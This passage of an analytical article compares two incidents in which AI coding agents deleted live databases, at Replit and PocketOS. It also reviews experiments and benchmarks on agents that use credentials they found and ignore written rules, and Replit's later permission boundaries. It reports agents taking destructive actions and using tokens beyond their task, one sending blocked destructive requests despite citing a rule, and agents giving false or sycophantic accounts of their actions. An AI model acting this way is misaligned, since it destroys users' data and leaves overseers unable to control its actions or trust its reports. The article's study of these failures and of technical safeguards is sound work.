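Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, then published its answer. The agent began with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and admitted that it had guessed. It then quoted one of the "system rules" it operated under: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with a force push and a hard reset as examples, "unless the user explicitly requests them". A force push can overwrite the shared history of a project's code, and a hard reset discards changes that a developer hasn't yet saved to that history.

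As with replit.md, the wording of the rules is known only because the agent quoted it. Crane wrote that the system rules were consistent with both Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, so it is unclear which company wrote which rules.

Cursor probably wrote the Git rule. It reads like a vendor's standard text, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a very similar rule. *Claude Code Default Git Instructions*, by david-crespo, reproduces that rule, which bans "destructive git commands", lists several examples including the same two, and makes the same exception for explicit requests. The resemblance is only suggestive because Claude Code is a different product, but Crane also attributed the ban on destructive operations to Cursor later in his post.

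"NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" is more likely to be PocketOS's own wording, since few software companies would include that sentence in a product for customers. It may not have been a standing rule. Crane didn't publish the exact question he asked the agent, so the agent could have been quoting an angry message he sent after the deletion.

### The right adjective and the wrong noun

Deleting a live database is destructive on any ordinary reading, though "irreversible" is harder to defend, for the same reason as in Lemkin's case. But the agent called Railway's API with curl, a general program for sending web requests, rather than running a Git command. The "etc" after the rule's two examples extends the list only to other Git commands.

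The agent addressed this gap by arguing that deleting a database volume was "far worse than a force push". This is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, since someone who wants the agent to ask before discarding a day's code presumably also wants it to ask before discarding every customer's bookings. But the agent made this argument to the database's owner after the deletion, and nothing in the published record shows that it had connected the rule with the request before sending it.

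Near the end of his post, Crane restates the rule without the noun, as Cursor's "don't run destructive operations" rule, which would have covered the deletion. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses caused by AI systems, infers that PocketOS had "apparently" prohibited the agent from touching production. Neither quoted rule mentions production. PocketOS may still have had such a rule, since Crane referred to "explicit safety rules" in the project's configuration but didn't publish them.

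The ban on guessing fits the act better because it doesn't depend on the agent correctly identifying what a command will affect. If the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, it broke that rule. But the rule is hard to obey, because an agent has to notice that it is guessing, and one that is confident in a mistake has little reason to check.

### The two prohibitions compared

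| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | change | run (Git rule); guess |
| Object | none given, so any change | destructive or irreversible Git commands; none given for guessing |
| Exception | explicit permission | the user's explicit request; none given for guessing |
| Did the words cover the act? | Yes | Git rule: no. Guessing: yes, if the agent's account is right |
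| What the agent said it had believed | the database was already empty and the push was safe | the deletion would affect only staging |
| What its credentials allowed | changes to the one database, which held live data | access to everything in the Railway account |
| Evidence for the command | the agent's confession | Crane's post and Railway's own account |

The PocketOS agent could tell from the name `volumeDelete` that it was deleting a volume, even if it was wrong about which data would be lost. The Replit agent's command, `npm run db:push`, doesn't mention deletion. A plain ban on deleting anything without permission would therefore have been easier to apply at PocketOS than at Replit, though neither of the quoted rules was such a ban.

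The two exceptions are similar. Lemkin's agent had to wait for permission, and the Git rule requires the user to request the command. Neither agent met its condition. The PocketOS agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything.

Lemkin's agent was using the database it normally worked with, whereas the PocketOS agent went looking for a token. Crane had created the token it found to manage web domains and had "no idea" it could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab disagreed, listing tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that Railway's setup process made it easy to create one with access to the whole account. A project token would have limited the damage to one project, but Abdelwahab's description doesn't suggest that it would have limited the agent to managing domains. Neither of the two rules the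 agent quoted forbids using a token found in an unrelated file.

The PocketOS deletion is better documented than Lemkin's. Railway and Crane published the same request, and Railway confirmed that it came from an agent using a token stored on the user's machine.

The explanations in both cases rest on weak evidence. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that agents can be sycophantic. For example, the agent claimed to have violated every principle it was given, but read literally, the Git rule it had just quoted had not been broken. According to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, matching records of the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls and its credentials would have strengthened the evidence. Similar records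 are missing for Lemkin's agent.

### Why two cases give no success rate

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare the two incidents with a third and note that each time, instructions failed to stop the agent and the data was recovered from a layer it couldn't reach. That description is fair, but people rarely post about an agent that read a rule and obeyed it. The list of earlier Cursor failures in Crane's post is selective in the same way. It includes a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands.

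The incidents show that written rules can fail, but not how often they succeed. They also don't show whether Lemkin's broad wording was better or worse than the narrow Git rule, because the models, the tools and the agents' access differed too.

### What the 2026 experiments measured

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a written rule in a setup much like the one at PocketOS. The token for the job had expired or belonged to the wrong environment. A token with much wider access sat in a file the task didn't need, and the project's documents described a destructive admin request as an incident procedure. Three coding agents each worked on five small projects under three conditions: no rules file, a one-page rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length. The rules file barred the agents from using any credential they hadn't been given for the task. Judging by one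 agent's final message, it also required a second person to confirm any destructive call. All the targets were mock services.

| Runs in which... | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent tried the destructive route | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| a destructive call succeeded | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| the found token reached the service | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
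| the agent sought a person's confirmation | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

We can learn little about the rule from the second row. Dhuri mistakenly ran the first two conditions only with a filter that blocked destructive requests, and the neutral-file condition only without it. He also gives no verdict, because he had planned on at least 20 runs per condition first. Even zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

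The third row is more encouraging for written rules. All nine uses of the found token came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, which used it in all five of its runs without a file. With the rules file, no found token got through in its five runs. But in one of those runs, the agent sent seven requests to the destructive route, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file, and the filter blocked them all. Its final message cited the rule about a second person's confirmation, so it had evidently read the rule and sent the requests anyway.

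In another part of the experiment, agents differed in how they treated a rule's examples. The rule required a safeguard against duplicate requests wherever a request could be retried, and its examples were webhooks (automatic messages between services) and payment calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the safeguard to parts of the app that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents tested lost less than 2.5 points. An agent that applied rules as broadly as Codex CLI did might have extended a ban on destructive Git commands to a database volume, but users couldn't count on every agent to do so.

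Kaya and colleagues measured what agents do with a powerful credential when no rule forbids its use. They gave small open models database tasks under restricted accounts and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The four main models saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the agent used it to change a table's structure as the user had requested, which its own account couldn't do. In a task about freeing disk space, after PostgreSQL refused to drop or truncate a table, the agent deleted rows from the same table with `DELETE` in 6 of 36 trials. These models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the rates may not apply to a model such as Opus 4.6.

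Kaya and colleagues cite higher figures for harmful actions in general. The SABER benchmark found rates above 54% in every model it tested, with little difference between small and large ones. OpenAI reported progress in its February 2026 safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward if it left them alone. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, gives successive Codex models' scores for avoiding destructive actions as 66%, 76% and 88%, and notes that the latest score still leaves 12%. A model can avoid destructive actions without a written ban, so these scores don't measure how often models obey one.

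*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports that permission rules combined with purpose-built tools reduced misbehaviour by up to 52%. That figure is for the rules and tools together, so it doesn't show how much the rules alone would have reduced misbehaviour.

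## What did Replit put in place of the instruction?

Replit gave each app a second database and stopped its agent from changing the one that holds live records. Of Replit's changes, only this one clearly stops an agent that ignores its user. A deletion can still reach live data when the user publishes the app, though Replit now asks for approval first. Replit also added a planning mode, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and extended the restore tools. It doesn't appear to offer a way to lock a project's code against the agent.

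| Change | When it arrived | What it limits | If the agent ignores instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | beta in July 2025 | an object: the production database | still blocks direct changes |
| Access to documentation | 1 August 2025 | nothing | no protection |
| Plan mode | 5 September 2025 | a verb, "modify", for a period | unclear |
| Approval when publishing | some time after the beta | changes to the production database's structure | works if the user heeds the warning |
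| Checkpoints and restore | before the incident, with later additions | nothing, but can reverse a loss | works within a time limit |

### Two databases

According to the software vendor Tessl, Replit introduced the separate databases on the Monday after Masad's apology. It first offered them in beta for new apps and promised to move existing apps automatically.

Replit's *Development and production databases* states that the agent can create and modify tables in the development database but cannot change the production database. This is a permission boundary, a technical limit on what an agent's credentials can reach. It holds whatever the agent decides, even if the agent forgets a rule against deleting data or doesn't recognise that a command will delete it. An agent that mistakenly runs `npm run db:push`, or a test that clears every table, can damage only the development database.

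Older apps got this protection much later. Replit told owners of some published apps to move off an older shared database before it shut down on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin lost his records. It warned that those who didn't move risked "downtime or permanent data loss". Replit had previously said users wouldn't need to do this work.

SaaStr believes that separate databases would have prevented its loss entirely. That depends on whether Lemkin had published the app, because Replit creates the production database only when the user publishes. Before then, any real contacts the user has loaded are in the development database, where the agent can delete them. Masad's reference to a "production database" suggests that the app was live, but this is weak evidence because there was only one database for everything. If Lemkin was still building an unpublished demo, the same command could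 empty his tables today, and he would again need a rollback.

### What the agent can reach in production

Since 13 February 2026, the agent has been able to query production data in read-only mode, according to Replit's release notes. It reads a replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date, so it can look for a missing record without being able to delete any.

This restriction applies to databases that Replit manages. Some apps use an outside database, such as one from Supabase, and keep its address and password in the project's settings. If those credentials open the live database and the agent can use them, Replit's separation doesn't protect it. The same would presumably be true if a user pasted the production database's connection string into a file or chat, since the string includes the password. Replit warns users not to do this and lets them generate new credentials if the old ones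 leak. The PocketOS agent similarly found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

The boundary limits what the agent can do in its own session, but the agent also writes the published app's code, which has to be able to change production data. Suppose the agent adds a start-up script that clears old test records and gets the condition wrong. Once the user publishes, the script runs with the app's credentials and deletes real records. A user in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a thread on Replit's forum, had set up his published app to run his own database changes from a start-up script, so this route to production exists.

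### How a deletion reaches live data

Suppose the user in the earlier example has published the app with three companies and four executives. The development and production databases now both have `companies` and `executives` tables. While tidying up, the agent drops `executives` from the development database and removes the table's description from the code. The four executive records in production are untouched. A week later, the user publishes a new page design.

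Replit compares the structure of the two databases and finds a table in production that development no longer has. An adapted version of Drizzle's tool then writes the statement that would drop it. Thom explains that Replit chose a deterministic method, so the same difference should always produce the same statements, and the agent doesn't write them. Replit runs the statement on a temporary copy of the production database. The Publish pane flags changes that could remove data, and the user can open a preview of the app running on the altered copy. If the user approves, Replit drops the production table, including its four records.

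This is close to what Lemkin had asked for in replit.md. Replit shows the proposed change and waits for permission, and it doesn't rely on the agent to do either. But it asks only when the user publishes, perhaps long after the agent made the change. Someone who only wants the new page design online may accept a warning about a table without much thought. The preview may not reveal the problem either, because an app whose code no longer mentions executives will run well without their data.

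Publishing copies the structure of the development database but not its rows. If the agent had deleted all four development rows and kept the table, Replit would have found no difference in structure, and production would have kept its records. The same would be true if the agent had dropped the table and created an identical empty one, which is roughly what Lemkin's agent said it had done.

### Plan mode

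Replit released the chat-only mode that Masad had promised seven weeks after Lemkin found his data gone. It called this Plan mode and intended it for asking questions, brainstorming and planning (Replit, 2025). According to Replit's *Plan mode*, the user turns it on beside the chat box and can then talk to the agent "without modifying your project's code or data". The agent can draw up a list of tasks, and it starts building when the user approves them.

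It is unclear whether Plan mode would stop an agent that tried to make a change anyway. According to a summary of Replit's *Introducing Plan Mode*, the mode prevents the agent from modifying code. The public descriptions are consistent with either removing the agent's editing tools, which would be a permission boundary, or just telling the model not to use them, which would be another written instruction, this time from Replit.

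In the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a user asked the agent whether Plan mode was "100% guaranteed" to leave files alone. The agent said no, and explained that the safety came from human oversight, not a technical restriction. The user decided that the mode was too dangerous to use. But the agent was only interpreting Replit's documentation, and it may have been wrong about the guarantee. It also told him that planning was free, whereas Replit states that it charges for all work in Plan mode, so the agent was wrong about that unless the price had changed.

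Asking the agent to create a file in Plan mode would be a poor test of whether the mode blocks edits. If the agent created the file, that would show nothing blocked it, but if it refused, it might still have had its editing tools. A list from Replit of the tools available in each mode would answer the question.

Another page of Replit's current documentation, *Plan vs build mode*, makes the mode sound less important. It says users can request a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode". Users who want only a plan must say so explicitly, and the page recommends asking the agent to plan first and wait before implementing. This is again a written instruction, not very different from Lemkin's. The two pages may describe different stages of a changing product, so anyone who needs the agent to make no changes would do well to check for the switch before relying on a written instruction.

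### Documentation and restore tools

Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's full documentation, in response to the agent's false claim that Lemkin couldn't roll back the database. This access doesn't restrict what the agent can do, and it hasn't made the agent reliable about its own platform. The user in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture* had been correcting the agent since October, and it still treated development and production as sharing a database.

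Users could already restore earlier versions before the incident, and Replit had added previews of old checkpoints in May, two months earlier (Replit, 2025). According to Neon, a later version of the feature restored the code, the database and the agent's memory together, so the whole app returned to the same moment. Brewster and Chávez, in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, present this kind of reversibility as a way to make agents safe. It lets an agent make mistakes freely, provided someone notices them in time.

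Separating the databases has complicated recovery. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint "never touches your production database", so the rollback that restored Lemkin's data would not bring back a production table today. Production has its own restore function, which by default can return the database to any second in the past seven days. Users can shorten that window to six hours or turn it off, and those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. Paying users can also schedule daily backups.

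A production restore replaces the whole database, so it also removes newer data. Suppose a user publishes the change that drops `executives` at noon on Monday and notices the loss on Wednesday. Restoring Monday morning's data brings back the four executives but removes every company that customers have added since. After that, the user can restore an earlier point but not a later one, so it would be wise to copy the newer records first.

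Rollback can also undo a freeze. It returns the project's files and the agent's memory to their earlier state, so a freeze that the user declared after the checkpoint, in the chat or in replit.md, would presumably disappear with everything else. The user would have to declare it again. (The documentation is inconsistent about the development database. *Data recovery* includes it in every rollback, while Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* says that the user has to select it.)

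### What would a real freeze need?

Before Replit released the planning mode it had promised, SaaStr objected that it "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". SaaStr called for deployment controls that block unauthorised changes, whether a person or software makes them.

The objection is mostly right. Even if Replit enforces Plan mode strictly, the mode lasts only until someone approves a plan or turns it off. It also applies only to one chat, and each member of a team can start new chats with the agent on the same project, so one person could be planning under a freeze while a colleague's agent rewrites the code.

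A real freeze would make the project's files read-only for the agent, withdraw any database credentials that allow changes, and block publishing. It would also prevent the agent from lifting the freeze and name a person who can. Replit users can set up some of this today.

Files have the weakest protection. Replit has described isolating its agent at the operating-system level to prevent it from accidentally erasing key files, so the company evidently knows how to protect files from the agent. But the page descriptions in its main documentation index don't mention a code freeze or a way for users to make files read-only for the agent. The closest feature is a background task, in which the agent works separately and, by default, waits for the user to review and apply the result. This comes close to enforcing Lemkin's order to show all proposed changes, as long as nobody turns on the option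 to apply them automatically.

Replit has blocked the agent from changing the production database. The agent can still change the development database, because its sessions connect to that database automatically, and the documentation describes no way to turn off the connection during a freeze. But users can restore the development database from a checkpoint.

Someone working alone can block publication simply by not publishing. For larger companies, Replit's Enterprise settings let administrators control how a team publishes. Its access levels also distinguish an Editor from a Publisher, which suggests that a person can be allowed to change an app without being allowed to release it.

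A Replit user can easily keep a deployment freeze, but a code freeze still depends largely on the agent following instructions. A user could store the approved code on a protected branch in an outside repository and withhold the password from the agent. The agent could then still damage the working copy, but not the approved version.

Lemkin may not have needed a full lock, since a strictly enforced Plan mode would have let him discuss his ideas safely. A full lock would matter more to a team approaching a release, when a stray edit could reach customers.

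### Costs and later losses

The new arrangement is harder for people who chose Replit so that they wouldn't have to think about databases. In *Database Sync after deployment*, a user needed someone to explain that changing a quantity from 10 to 5 in development would leave it at 10 in production. Experienced people struggle too. The person who started the thread on moving databases had first worked with databases in 1989, and couldn't find a safe way to change the type of a column that already held live data. Another user in that thread intentionally had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. He had turned off Replit's automatic database changes, but a dialog about the conflict appeared anyway, and he didn't know whether clicking "Submit" would alter production.

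The publishing check can also fail. The owner of a very large app reports in *Failed to check for database diff* that he couldn't publish because Replit couldn't complete the comparison. He tried to fix this by dropping production tables he thought were unused, cutting the total from 993 to 630, but it made no difference. In *Blocker*, a version mismatch in a mapping extension meant that a user had to either overwrite production or cancel publishing. Both failures added to the risk to production data that the check is meant to reduce.

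Replit also charges for planning. One user in *Plan Mode is 3 months old* said the charge was usually under $2 but couldn't tell how Replit calculated it. Another replied that planning was "mission critical" and pleaded with the first user not to even hint at removing the mode.

Users have reported further losses since the split, but nobody has verified these reports, and they don't show how common such losses are. The user who had been correcting his agent since October wrote that Replit "lost" his production database by connecting the app to a different one. He spent eight hours convincing the agent of its mistake and helping it find the right database. Keeping the agent from editing production records doesn't prevent the app from being connected to the wrong database.

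In *Anyone else having trouble with their Database in Replit?*, a user who couldn't publish asked the agent for help, and it deleted many rows of data while trying to fix the problem. The user reverted the changes but still couldn't publish. Replit had told the user that it couldn't create a production database until the app had a development one, so the app may never have had separate databases, which would have left the rows where the agent could delete them.
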